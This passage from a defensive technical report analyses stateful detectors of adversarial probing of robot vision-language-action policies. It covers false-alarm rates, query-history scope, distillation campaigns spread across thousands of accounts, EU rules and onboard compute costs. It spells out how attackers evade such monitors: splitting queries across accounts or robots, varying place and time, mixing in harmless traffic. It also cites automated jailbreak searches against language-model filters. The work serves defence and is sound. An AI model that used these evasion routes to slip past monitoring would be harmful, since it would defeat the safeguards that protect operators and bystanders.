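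Lee and colleagues look for serial correlation because an attacker uses the model's answers to choose the next input. A more basic difficulty with using this test on robots is that their inputs also depend on the model's earlier answers when there is no attacker. When the policy detects an obstacle and turns the robot, for example, the turn changes the view in the next image. Even a perfect test for this dependence would therefore flag normal driving.

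A defender could try to remove the expected drift before running the test. Testing the changes from one score to the next doesn't work, because if the scores contain independent noise, neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5, which would also trigger the alarm in a long sequence. It might be better to record how the score usually varies with distance and test only the deviations from this curve. The defender would need a good curve for each type of object, and perhaps for different weather.

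The second phase also assumes that the model gives a score for each label, as a sign classifier does. Some VLAs choose their actions from a fixed set of tokens, which would provide similar scores, but others output continuous actions. For those, the detector would have to track another number, such as the planned speed, which is strongly correlated from one moment to the next because robots don't change speed instantly.

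### The closest tests on video

Park and colleagues' test of GWAD may have used the images most like those from a moving robot's camera. GWAD raised no false alarms on images from a moving vehicle but flagged 18% of successive film frames. Li and colleagues, who developed Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), used videos of people's faces. They picked 100 at random from a collection of 3,425, treated every frame as a query, and repeated this ten times. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the harmless frames, PIHA 23.66%, and QPA 0.23%.

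According to Li and colleagues, Blacklight and PIHA did badly because nearly identical frames occur whenever the view stays still, even for a second. QPA analyzes whole groups of queries, and the researchers found that harmless frames formed many scattered groups while an attack formed a single dense one.

A parked robot might not fit this pattern. It adds 600 frames of the same scene every minute, and if each frame shares 90% of its hashes with an earlier one, QPA's score for the group reaches about 540 after a minute. An attack with 200 queries that each share only 20% would score about 40. QPA's classifier might still recognise the parked robot's group as harmless from its shape, but Li and colleagues trained it on separate pictures rather than long recordings of a single scene.

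### A limit on what similarity can achieve

Hooda and colleagues prove an upper bound on the detection rate of any detector that compares inputs by similarity. They assume that the attacker adds Gaussian noise $\delta$, with standard deviation $\beta$, to each of an image's $d$ values. They also assume that the feature extractor $H$ stretches or shrinks distances only within fixed limits:

$$K_L\|x_1-x_2\|\;\leq\;\|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\|\;\leq\;K_U\|x_1-x_2\|$$

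The detector flags two inputs when their features are within a threshold $\tau$. Let $M$ be the average distance between two harmless inputs. By Markov's inequality, at most a share $K_UM/\tau$ of harmless pairs can be further apart than $\tau/K_U$. The detector flags all the other pairs, so keeping the false positive rate at $\alpha^{\text{fp}}$ requires

$$\tau\;\leq\;\frac{K_U M}{1-\alpha^{\text{fp}}}$$

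The detector can catch an attack query only if the attacker's step is no longer than $\tau/K_L$. Combining the two gives the bound on the detection rate:

$$\alpha^{\text{det}}\;\leq\;P\left(\|\delta\|\;\leq\;\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha^{\text{fp}}}\right)$$

For a large image, the length of the noise is almost always close to $\beta\sqrt d$. The bound is therefore close to 1 when the right-hand side of the inner inequality is clearly larger than $\beta\sqrt d$, and close to 0 when it is clearly smaller.

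For a 224 by 224 pixel image, which has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, an attacker's step with $\beta=0.01$ has a length of about 3.9. Two unrelated photos that differ by 60 levels in each value are about 91 apart, so the bound allows near-perfect detection. But two frames that differ by one level in each value are only about 1.5 apart. If the extractor $H$ preserves distances exactly ($K_U=K_L$) and all harmless pairs are like these frames, a detector with a low false positive rate can catch practically none of the attacker's queries. The bound no longer restricts detection once $K_U$ is more than about 2.6 times $K_L$, because the extractor could then push harmless frames apart while keeping attack queries together.

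Applying the result to robots this way is an inference, and it depends on which harmless pairs $M$ includes. Over a whole day, a delivery robot sees many streets, so the average distance between two of its frames is large and the bound imposes no real limit. But detectors like Blacklight compare each frame with all earlier ones, and a single near-duplicate is enough to trigger an alarm. The average over all pairs therefore greatly understates the robot's risk of false alarms.

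The assumption about $H$ also rules out any continuous extractor that outputs fewer numbers than it takes in, because such an extractor must give some different images almost the same features, which violates the lower limit. This excludes the encoder that Chen and colleagues use, which turns 3,072 colour values into 256 numbers. The extractors in Blacklight and PIHA don't meet the assumption either, because, as Hooda and colleagues acknowledge, they aren't continuous. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why the spread of harmless inputs matters than for predicting how a particular detector will behave.

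The bound also reveals little about how lowering the false positive rate affects detection, since going from 1% to 0.1% changes the permitted threshold by less than 1%. Measurements show the trade-off more clearly. In the early tests of Blacklight on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues let the Boundary Attack change the image four times as much as usual, and detection fell to 40% of attacks. Requiring more than 15 matching hashes instead of more than 25 brought detection back to 95%, but raised the false positive rate from about zero to 0.74%.

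An attacker can take larger steps to avoid detection, but Hooda and colleagues found that larger steps gave worse estimates of the gradient, so following those estimates raised the model's loss less. A person with a printed sign doesn't estimate gradients this way, so they don't have this problem.

### How false alarms add up

A false positive rate that sounds low can still produce many alarms on a robot because it processes so many frames. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT ran at 10.4 decisions a second on a desktop graphics card. At ten frames a second, a robot processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 0.1% gives 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. The rates measured so far would give:

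| Detector and harmless data | False positive rate | False alarms an hour at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' detector, CIFAR-10 pictures in random order | 0.1% | 36 |
| QPA, face videos | 0.23% | 83 |
| Blacklight with the lower matching threshold, CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.74% | 266 |
| PIHA, face videos | 23.66% | 8,518 |
| Blacklight, face videos | 31.68% | 11,405 |

The figures in the first and third rows are probably too optimistic for a robot because they come from unrelated pictures. But many false alarms would come from consecutive frames of one scene, and an operator could group these into a single incident. Without grouping, the detector could flag no more than one harmless frame in 288,000 if it is to raise only one false alarm in an eight-hour shift.

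Counting whole sessions, such as one delivery each, gives more manageable numbers, but most alarms may still be false because attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of sessions is hostile, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\,\alpha^{\text{det}}}{\pi\,\alpha^{\text{det}}+(1-\pi)\,\alpha^{\text{fp}}}$$

Suppose one session in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches every hostile session but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 sessions, it would raise one real alarm and about ten false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

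| Hostile sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 50% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching more attacks. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 100% less than doubles the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises that share more than fivefold. The rate of one hostile session in 10,000 is an assumption. If attacks are ten times rarer, the share in the second row falls from 9% to about 1%.

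Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after each alarm. Someone who reviews recordings at the end of the day could check 11 alarms to find one attack, but a robot that stopped for every alarm would stop unnecessarily ten times for each attack it caught. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% per session. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the robot's maker would have to run the detector on about 30,000 harmless sessions without a single false alarm.

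## Whose queries to compare: accounts, owners and fleets

The queries a detector compares also affect how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises. The scope of the query history can be one session, such as a single delivery or conversation, or everything from one account, one robot, one place or a whole fleet. The history also has a time limit, since nobody keeps queries forever.

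The detector by Chen and colleagues keeps a separate query history for each user, while Blacklight keeps a single history for all users. Li and colleagues expect the service to erase Blacklight's history every day or two.

Neither design works well against the person outside the flats. Suppose the delivery company has nine robots and sends a different one past each afternoon. Each robot sees only one sign and has no others in its own history to compare it with. A shared history for the whole fleet would help, but if the company erases it every two days, it never contains more than two of the nine signs.

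### Ten thousand queries over a hundred robots

Suppose ten people work together against a fleet of 100 delivery robots. Each person stands at a different spot, and every robot passes every spot once a day. The ten show each passing robot one version of a sign and share their results each evening. In ten days they make 10,000 queries, 100 of them to each robot. At 30 seconds a query, this takes each person 50 minutes a day.

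The company stores one image per encounter and uses Chen and colleagues' rule, which allows at most one alarm every 51 queries. If the queries fall evenly into $h$ separate histories, the number of alarms $D$ from $Q$ queries is at most

$$D\;\leq\;h\left\lfloor\frac{Q}{51\,h}\right\rfloor$$

Even if the detector recognises every version of the sign, the scope makes a large difference:

| Scope of each history | Queries in each history | Most alarms possible | Earliest alarm |
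|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet, ten days | 10,000 | 196 | After 3 minutes |
| Fleet, one day | 1,000 | 190 | After 3 minutes |
| Place, ten days | 1,000 | 190 | After 26 minutes |
| Place, one day | 100 | 100 | After 26 minutes |
| Robot, ten days | 100 | 100 | On the sixth day |
| Robot, one day | 10 | 0 | Never |

The times assume that all ten people start together. With a ten-day history on each robot, every robot raises exactly one alarm, and an operator who looks at the robots separately could easily dismiss each one as false. If the fleet had 200 robots and the attackers divided the same queries among them, each robot would receive 50 and none would raise an alarm.

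Comparing queries by place works almost as well as comparing them across the fleet, because here the robots move around and the attackers don't. But each attacker could easily move to a new spot halfway through the day's work, and then no more than 50 signs would appear in any one place.

### What a wider history costs

Comparing queries across a wider history finds more attacks because there are more pairs to check, but harmless pairs can match too. With $h$ histories of $m$ encounters each, comparing queries only within each history gives about $hm^2/2$ pairs. Merging the histories gives about $(hm)^2/2$, or $h$ times as many.

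Suppose each of the 100 robots has 500 encounters a day, and any two harmless encounters have a one-in-a-million chance of matching. Keeping a separate daily history for each robot would produce about 12 false matches a day across the fleet, while a single shared history would produce about 1,250. To get back to 12, the detector would need a false-match rate 100 times lower.

The real number would probably be higher, because the robots in one fleet see the same streets. If all 100 robots passed the same shop sign each day, they would add 100 similar images to the fleet history, enough to trigger an alarm under the 50-neighbour rule. A fleet detector would therefore have to look for objects that change slightly between encounters, rather than ones that merely recur.

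Storage is a smaller problem. An encoding of 256 numbers takes about a kilobyte, so the fleet's 50,000 daily encounters would add 50 megabytes a day. Keeping one compressed image of 100 kilobytes per encounter would add 5 gigabytes a day, which is still not much for a server.

The privacy problem is harder to reduce. Chen and colleagues mention the risk of storing users' queries for longer than necessary, but those users chose to upload their images. A robot's queries include pictures of people who never agreed to be photographed. Fingerprints like Blacklight's help because nobody can practically turn them back into images, but fingerprints from different robots can match only if all the robots use the same secret number. An intruder with root access to one robot could then read the secret for the whole fleet. The maker could avoid this by computing the fingerprints on its own servers, but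 then the robots would have to upload their images.

### Networks of accounts at AI developers

Companies that host language models already deal with attackers who use thousands of accounts. Most of these attackers want to copy the model by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Their campaigns are good evidence of how attackers divide up their queries and how a host can regroup them. Because distillation can use every answer, whether or not the query fools the model, these campaigns are only weak evidence of how easily a host would notice a search for an adversarial patch.

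Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI labs. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a later letter from Anthropic about operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the peak of the Alibaba traffic between May and July. For OpenAI, Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports a campaign that reached 4,000 users in two days.

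| Campaign | Reported by | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, to February 2026 | Anthropic | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Euronext | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | The Jerusalem Post | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| OpenAI's models, 24–25 July | Johnson | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

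Four prompts per account are far too few for a detector that keeps one history per client, as PRADA and Chen and colleagues' detector do. OpenAI found the campaign because prompts from thousands of users fitted the same extraction pattern. It first saw low-level activity on 1 July but didn't stop the operation until 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had grown to 15,000. It also isn't sure that all the activity was related. This is hard to establish when a history covers many accounts, because unrelated people can send similar queries.

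The attackers who targeted Anthropic sent far more queries per account, but their individual prompts looked ordinary. In one typical prompt, they told the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looked suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing, IP addresses and other request metadata. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests, much as adding harmless images kept GWAD from detecting an attack.

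A company that hosts a robot policy would face the same problem. If an attacker split DURA's 204,800 queries evenly among 4,096 accounts, each account would send 50, one too few to trigger Chen and colleagues' detector. A proxy network of 20,000 accounts would be more than large enough. A history covering all accounts would still contain thousands of nearly identical camera images. For the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues studied automated searches against language model safeguards in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026). The searches took 660,000 to 800,000 queries, cost a few hundred dollars and raised many flags, and the paper recommends monitoring across batches of queries.

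Even a history of every query one company receives can be too narrow. According to a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the distillers spread their requests over several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch automatically when one route closes. Some resellers also hide data about who sent a request. The agencies recommend comparing activity across all these companies. Robot companies' records can be incomplete in a similar way. The traffic cones in San Francisco stopped both Cruise's and Waymo's cars, but each company's records would cover only its own cars. If a robot maker uses another company's planner through a single account, the planner's host may see the maker's whole fleet as one customer.

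An account is also weak evidence of who is using it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with invented identities and stolen cards, and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. When a service uses a stolen key, the attacker's queries appear in the innocent customer's history.

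Attackers evidently replace accounts without much trouble, as Li and colleagues assumed. OpenAI now removes whole networks of accounts at once, thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to the Chinese news report 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). According to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), OpenAI began limiting the number of paid accounts per device and payment card around 2 November. Such limits make each extra account more expensive and give the defender another way to link accounts.

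Sweeps this large can ban harmless users. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that on 8 November many people, including subscribers who paid $200 a month, complained that they had lost their ChatGPT accounts without warning. Some told 机器之心 that they had never shared an account or resold access. These are users' own claims, so they don't show how many bans were mistakes. If OpenAI removed 20,000 accounts in a week and was wrong about only 1% of them, 200 people would wrongly lose their accounts. In an earlier case, a security researcher waited 11 days before OpenAI apologised and restored the account.

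### Who the user is when a passer-by holds up a sign

Someone who probes a delivery robot by showing it a sign is probably a passer-by with no account, rather than the robot's owner or the customer waiting for a parcel. If the company records the sign under the customer's account, closing that account punishes the wrong person, as it would if an attacker had used the customer's stolen access key. A household robot has the same problem with speech, because the owner's account covers the whole family, their guests and the television.

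Location is the easiest substitute for an account. The nine signs outside the flats all appeared within a few metres of each other, so a history of that stretch of pavement would include them all even if nine different robots had seen them. The time of day narrows the search further if the person always comes out in the afternoon. An attacker can easily evade both checks by varying where and when they show the signs. A record of what happens outside one building every afternoon also reveals a lot about the people who live there, even without names or faces.

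The history would have to cover at least nine days to include all nine signs. Keeping images of people that long could be hard to justify in the EU. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices recommend deleting most footage after a few days and say that storage beyond 72 hours needs more justification. A three-day history would contain three or four of the signs.

A detector could also look for a recurring object, such as the same board with different shapes on it. It would need to crop the board out of each image and compare only the boards. The maker could then delete the rest of the image, which is better for privacy. However, some objects, such as car number plates, identify people almost as well as faces do. The attacker can also avoid a match by using a new piece of cardboard each day.

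Harmless objects change too. A café that rewrites its blackboard every morning leaves the same trace as the person outside the flats, with one board in one place that looks slightly different each day. Combining place, object and time wouldn't separate the two, but the robot's behaviour might, if it slowed down or hesitated in front of some of the attacker's signs and ignored the menus. Someone who looked at the pictures would probably see the difference too.

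Recognising the person would link signs across places, robots and days. But the robots would have to scan everyone's face to find one attacker. EU data protection law prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, which passers-by haven't given. A fleet that scanned 50,000 people a day against a list of 100 suspects would also wrongly identify about five people a day if each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. An attacker could avoid recognition by covering their face or sending a friend.

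### What carmakers and robot makers have to record

In the EU, UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to continually monitor the cars they have sold and to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. It has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The vehicles must provide enough data to analyse both successful and failed attacks afterwards. At least once a year, the carmaker must report its monitoring results to the authority that approved the vehicle.

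This is a form of fleet history, and in principle it could include the eight signs that failed. But the regulation doesn't specify which inputs to store or how to compare them. Its annex of threats lists false satellite-positioning messages and interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, but not adversarial examples. A carmaker could therefore monitor for probing of its perception model under this regulation, but could probably gain approval without doing so. The regulation protects the privacy of owners and drivers, particularly their right to consent, but doesn't mention the pedestrians whom the cameras record.

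Pavement delivery robots fall outside Regulation 155, but two EU product laws can apply to them. One is the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including for products sold before that date. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. If attackers started using a flaw like the Bluetooth one in the Unitree G1, the maker would have to report it on this schedule.

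A sign that reliably stops a robot might also count, because the act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The first eight signs would not count, because they exploited nothing. The act allows voluntary reports of threats and near misses, so a maker could still report those signs if it had noticed them.

The act's main requirements, including those on logging, apply from 11 December 2027. Products will have to record and monitor relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to it. Camera images of a sign would hardly count as such activity. Users must also be able to opt out of the logging, so an attacker who has bought a robot for practice could opt out.

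The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has more to do with physical harm. Control systems will have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. That seems to cover a sign that makes a robot arm hit someone, but probably not one that makes a delivery robot wait on the pavement. Makers must also enable a log of interventions and safety software versions that covers five years after each upload. The log could help investigators with a suspected break-in, but not with an attack that uses a sign, since a sign doesn't change any software.

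For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, the regulation also requires a year of data on the decisions of software-based safety systems. Of these requirements, this is the closest to a query history. The data might include the stop at the ninth sign, if a safety system caused it, but not necessarily the eight signs that the robot passed. It's unclear whether a policy that no longer learns after leaving the factory counts as self-evolving. The regulation also reserves this data for demonstrating compliance to the authorities, so a maker would presumably need separate permission under data protection law to search it for attacks across the fleet.

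The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. Those duties do not apply yet, and the act does not specify whether a maker should examine inputs one at a time or keep a history of them.

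## Time, memory and computing cost on a robot

A maker that keeps a query history can run the detector on the robot, where it shares a battery and processors with the policy, or on a remote server, where it depends on a network connection.

### How fast robots act

A robot that takes 50 actions a second has a control period of 20 milliseconds. Most VLAs can't produce an action that quickly, so they work in chunks. One call to the model outputs a series of future actions, and the robot carries them out while the model computes the next series. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, define the inference delay as

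$$d=\left\lfloor\frac{\delta}{\Delta t}\right\rfloor$$

where $\delta$ is the time the model takes to produce a chunk and $\Delta t$ is the control period. They cite 321 milliseconds for a version of OpenVLA optimised for speed, on a server graphics card. At 50 actions a second, the robot would carry out 16 actions before that chunk was ready.

A robot can therefore act often but still react slowly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that takes 100 milliseconds to run on a robot that acts every 20 milliseconds. The first action in a chunk relies on a camera image that is 100 milliseconds old, the second on one 120 milliseconds old, and so on. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), chunks last half a second to two seconds, and the policy receives no new information while the robot carries out actions from a chunk.

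Makers run their robot models on different hardware. Figure's *Helix* (2025) uses two low-power graphics processors inside the robot to run a large model for understanding the scene and a small one for movement. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) keeps most of the model in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot. NVIDIA timed its humanoid policy *GR00T N1* (2025) on a server card. *CT-VAM* (2026) and *LiteVLA-H* (2026) are smaller models that run on Jetsons, NVIDIA's computers for robots.

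| Policy | Hardware | One model call | Actions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | Two embedded graphics processors | At most 5 ms for movement, 110–140 ms for the large model | 200 |
| *Gemini Robotics* | Cloud and the robot's computer | About 250 ms, including the link | 50 |
| *GR00T N1* | L40 server card | 63.9 ms for 16 actions | – |
| *CT-VAM* | Jetson Orin NX | 200.6 ms | About 20 |
| *LiteVLA-H* | Jetson AGX Orin | 50.65 ms | 19.7 |

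Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, timed 18 open models on one Jetson AGX Thor, a newer and faster computer. A single call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds, and only 10 of the 19 configurations could keep up with 20 actions a second. Better software cut the time for π0.5 from 318 to 44 milliseconds. *EagleVLA* (2026) reports that a π0.5 call takes about 1.4 seconds on the older Jetson Orin. It also reports that a desktop RTX 4090 card would cut battery life to a sixth, so a robot maker can't easily fix slow calls by using a bigger processor.

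### Before the action or alongside it

A blocking check has to finish before the robot acts on an input, while a background check runs in parallel and gives its result after the robot has started to act.

*PhyAI* (2026) breaks the delay between the camera and the controller into observation, transfer, queueing, inference and handover. A blocking check adds its full duration to this delay, but a policy that works in chunks needs only one check per chunk. In CT-VAM, all but 0.6 milliseconds of the 200.6-millisecond delay overlaps with the robot's movement. Adding a 5-millisecond check would increase the part that doesn't overlap to 5.6 milliseconds, slowing the robot from about 20 to 19.5 actions a second. The same check would take up the entire control period of Helix's movement model.

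The effect of a delay depends on the task. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) added delays to simulated tasks with moving objects. The robot completed about 88% of the tasks when decisions took up to five times as long as normal, but 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty.

If a background check takes 150 milliseconds, a robot acting 50 times a second will have carried out seven more actions by the time the alarm comes. That is too late to prevent a sudden movement, but the delay hardly matters for detecting a search, which lasts minutes or days. An alarm about the third sign outside the flats could come an hour late and still arrive before the ninth sign. However, a background check can't withhold the answer to a suspicious query, and Blacklight's protection depends on withholding those answers.

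LiteVLA-H already runs slower work in the background. It takes about 165 milliseconds to describe the scene in three sentences, so it does this less often than it produces actions. A detector running in the background still competes for the processor. In one simulated set-up in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*, a model occupied a shared chip until it finished, and the robot missed 74% of its motor-control deadlines. The motor controller must therefore be able to interrupt the detector.

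### Timing the two-phase detector

Lee and colleagues report that their two-phase detector took 2.5 minutes to process about 30,000 ImageNet-size queries on a Xeon E5-2620 v4, an older server processor, without a graphics card:

$$\frac{150\ \text{s}}{30{,}000}=5\ \text{ms per query}$$

With four cores it took 1.2 minutes, or 2.4 milliseconds per query. Both times fit comfortably within a 20-millisecond control period.

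The number of queries is doubtful, though, because the paper's description of these test streams adds up to only 7,000 to 8,000 queries each. If that is right, one query took about 20 milliseconds on one core, or 9 to 10 on four, and a blocking check on one core would have no time to spare.

An average also doesn't show how long the slowest queries take, and those are the ones that miss deadlines. Most of the pictures in the described streams were unrelated to one another, whereas nearly every frame on a waiting robot would match earlier ones and need the second phase as well. A robot with three cameras would have three times as many images to check.

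Memory is much less of a problem. The detector used at most about 7.5 megabytes for its filters and 17.9 megabytes for stored confidence scores. Together, these take up about 0.02% of the 128 gigabytes of memory in a Jetson AGX Thor.

The server timings don't apply directly to a robot. Xu and colleagues found that the same serial image preparation ran five times faster on an AMD computer than on the Jetson's Arm processor. If a robot's processor were slower than the server's Xeon by the same factor, 5 milliseconds of work would take 25, but the Xeon is old enough that the robot's processor might even be faster. The policy also needs processor time. In the fastest version of GR00T N1.7, preparing the inputs on the Jetson's main processor took 39% of the time for each call.

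Detectors that use a neural network depend more on how fast the memory delivers data. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates a minimum of 108 milliseconds for its model on a desktop RTX 5090 and 340 on a Jetson AGX Thor. The two have similar computing power, but the Jetson's memory is more than six times slower. Software can matter as much. In *RIO* (2026), the same policy on the same arm took 130 milliseconds from observation to action with one software framework and 581 with another. A maker would therefore have to time the detector on the actual robot with the policy running, and record the slowest cases as well as the average.

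### Storing and searching the history

Suppose a detector stores each frame as 256 numbers of two bytes each. At ten frames a second, an eight-hour shift takes

$$256\times 2\times 10\times 3{,}600\times 8\approx 147\ \text{megabytes}$$

Storing the uncompressed images instead, at 224 by 224 pixels, would take about 43 gigabytes.

The simplest search compares each new frame with every stored one, so its time grows in proportion to the history. The Jetson AGX Thor can read at most 273 gigabytes a second from memory, which sets a minimum time for each search:

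| History | Stored frames | Size | Minimum time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, one shift | 288,000 | 147 MB | 0.5 ms |
| One robot, 30 shifts | 8.6 million | 4.4 GB | 16 ms |
| 100 robots, one shift | 28.8 million | 14.7 GB | 54 ms |
| 100 robots, 30 shifts | 864 million | 442 GB | 1.6 s, if it fitted in memory |

Real searches would take longer, but one robot could probably search every frame from its own shift. The maker would need a server or a faster method to search a month of frames from the whole fleet.

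Hashing is faster because the detector checks only the entries stored under a matching hash, so search time hardly grows as the history gets longer. But it finds only exact matches between pieces of the input, such as Blacklight's windows, and can miss images that are merely similar.

A Bloom filter saves memory as well. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, the computer uses several hash functions to pick positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To look an item up, it checks the same positions. If any bit is still 0, the item was never stored, and if all are 1, it probably was. The number of bits needed per item depends only on the acceptable error rate $p$:

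$$\frac{m}{n}=\frac{-\ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of bits and $n$ is the number of items. At the 5% error rate that Lee and colleagues chose, each item takes about 6.2 bits. A filter for 100,000 windows of 50 colour values each needs about 78 kilobytes, while storing the values themselves would take 5 megabytes.

The errors add up, however, because the detector looks up many windows per picture. With the ImageNet settings, it looks up 75 and treats the picture as similar if more than seven match. When the filter is full, about 3% of unrelated pictures would exceed that limit through filter errors alone, assuming the errors are independent, and the second phase then has to rule them out. An ordinary Bloom filter also can't show which earlier query matched, and the operator can't delete single items from it.

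At 75 windows per frame, 100,000 windows cover about 1,330 frames. If every window were new, a robot processing ten frames a second would fill the filter in a little over two minutes, and its error rate would then climb.

Expiry limits both memory use and search time. Lee and colleagues cap the number of groups of similar queries and drop the group that has gone longest without a new query. They kept at most 51 filters, presumably one for the whole history and 50 for the groups. If a moving robot starts a new group every ten seconds, a group that gets no new frames lasts about eight minutes. The group containing the first sign outside the flats would be dropped long before the second sign appeared.

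Storing one encoding per encounter would avoid this with little overhead, but the robot would first have to recognise when one encounter ends and the next begins.

### Cheap tests before costly ones

Layered checking applies a cheap test to every input and passes only suspicious ones to a costly test. If the cheap test costs $c_1$, the costly one $c_2$, and a share $e$ of inputs goes on to the second, the average cost is

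$$C=c_1+e\,c_2$$

The best evidence comes from language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks that seek help with weapons of mass destruction. The first layer is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model has already computed. For one pair of open models, the paper estimates that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate filter takes 8 billion.

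| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100% | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second layer. In the two-filter setup, the small filter used a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, for an average of 0.43 times the larger filter's compute. Replacing the small filter with a probe that uses almost no compute lowers this to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Layering explains only part of the reduction in the table, since an updated filter alone cut compute threefold between the second and third rows.

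The probe system uses less computing than the two filters, but it may not be more secure. Testers found one serious way around it in about 198,000 attempts and five around the two filters in 569,000, and one is too few to show a difference. These results are evidence that layering saves computing, but only weak evidence that it would catch someone probing a robot, because these filters judge what a conversation contains and don't look for a search across queries.

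The time saved depends on how many frames look suspicious. Suppose the fast test takes 1 millisecond and the slow one takes 50. If 5.5% of frames need both, the average is 3.75 milliseconds per frame. But if the fast test measures similarity and the robot is parked, perhaps 96% of frames would need both, raising the average to 49 milliseconds. A blocking check has to allow for the full 51 milliseconds in either case, so the slow test should run in the background.

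A detector on a robot could also reuse the model's own numbers. A VLA's vision encoder already turns every image into numbers, so storing a shortened version of them would take little extra computation. If the policy is a published model, though, the encoder can't be kept secret.

The robot's behaviour might make a better first layer of detection than similarity. An unexplained stop takes little computation to notice and could trigger a search back through the stored encounters. Outside the flats, the ninth sign would trigger that search, and the detector could then look for the other eight.

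### Sending data off the robot

A server can run a larger detector and compare a whole fleet. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, estimate that π0 takes 53 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor and 3 on a B100 server card. The link can easily use up that advantage. With their assumed link speeds, sending one frame and getting a short reply would take:

| Link | 512-byte encoding | Uncompressed 224 × 224 image |
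|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi 7 | 5 ms | 6 ms |
| 5G | 20 ms | 35 ms |
| 4G | 50 ms | 113 ms |
| 4G and a distant data centre | 250 ms | 315 ms |

*SLIM* (2025) measured a delay of about 5 milliseconds over Wi-Fi between a laptop and a robot dog, with spikes to 100, which its developers considered unacceptable for low-level motor control. At 50 actions a second, each control period lasts 20 milliseconds, so only the Wi-Fi link leaves time for a check within one period, and only while the connection is good. The link delays don't include the time the detector itself takes to run.

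A robot can keep moving through short interruptions. SLIM's low-level policy reuses the last command, and *Pixel* (2026) holds its last target when it runs out of actions. Some robots may have no connection, so a detector for them has to run on board. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* is a VLA for such robots.

Losing the connection mostly just delays a check that runs in the background. At ten encodings a second, an hour offline produces about 18 megabytes, which the robot could upload over 4G in about eight seconds once it reconnects. Each encoding must be stored with its time and place so that a late alarm can be matched to the right encounter. Sending uncompressed images instead would take about 12 megabits a second, nearly two thirds of the assumed 4G upload capacity, so the robot would be slow to catch up after a long gap.

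*Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) runs the heavy computing for robot control in the cloud and a lightweight safety check near the robot, a division that would also suit detection. If a blocking check runs only in the cloud, the robot has to either stop or act unchecked when the connection fails. An attacker who wants the robot to stop could then jam the signal instead of using a sign.

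## What to do after an alarm, and how to reveal less to a prober

An online service can refuse a suspicious query without much harm, because a legitimate user can try again. A robot has no equally safe option, because even if it ignores a camera image, it still has to move or stand still, and either could hurt someone.

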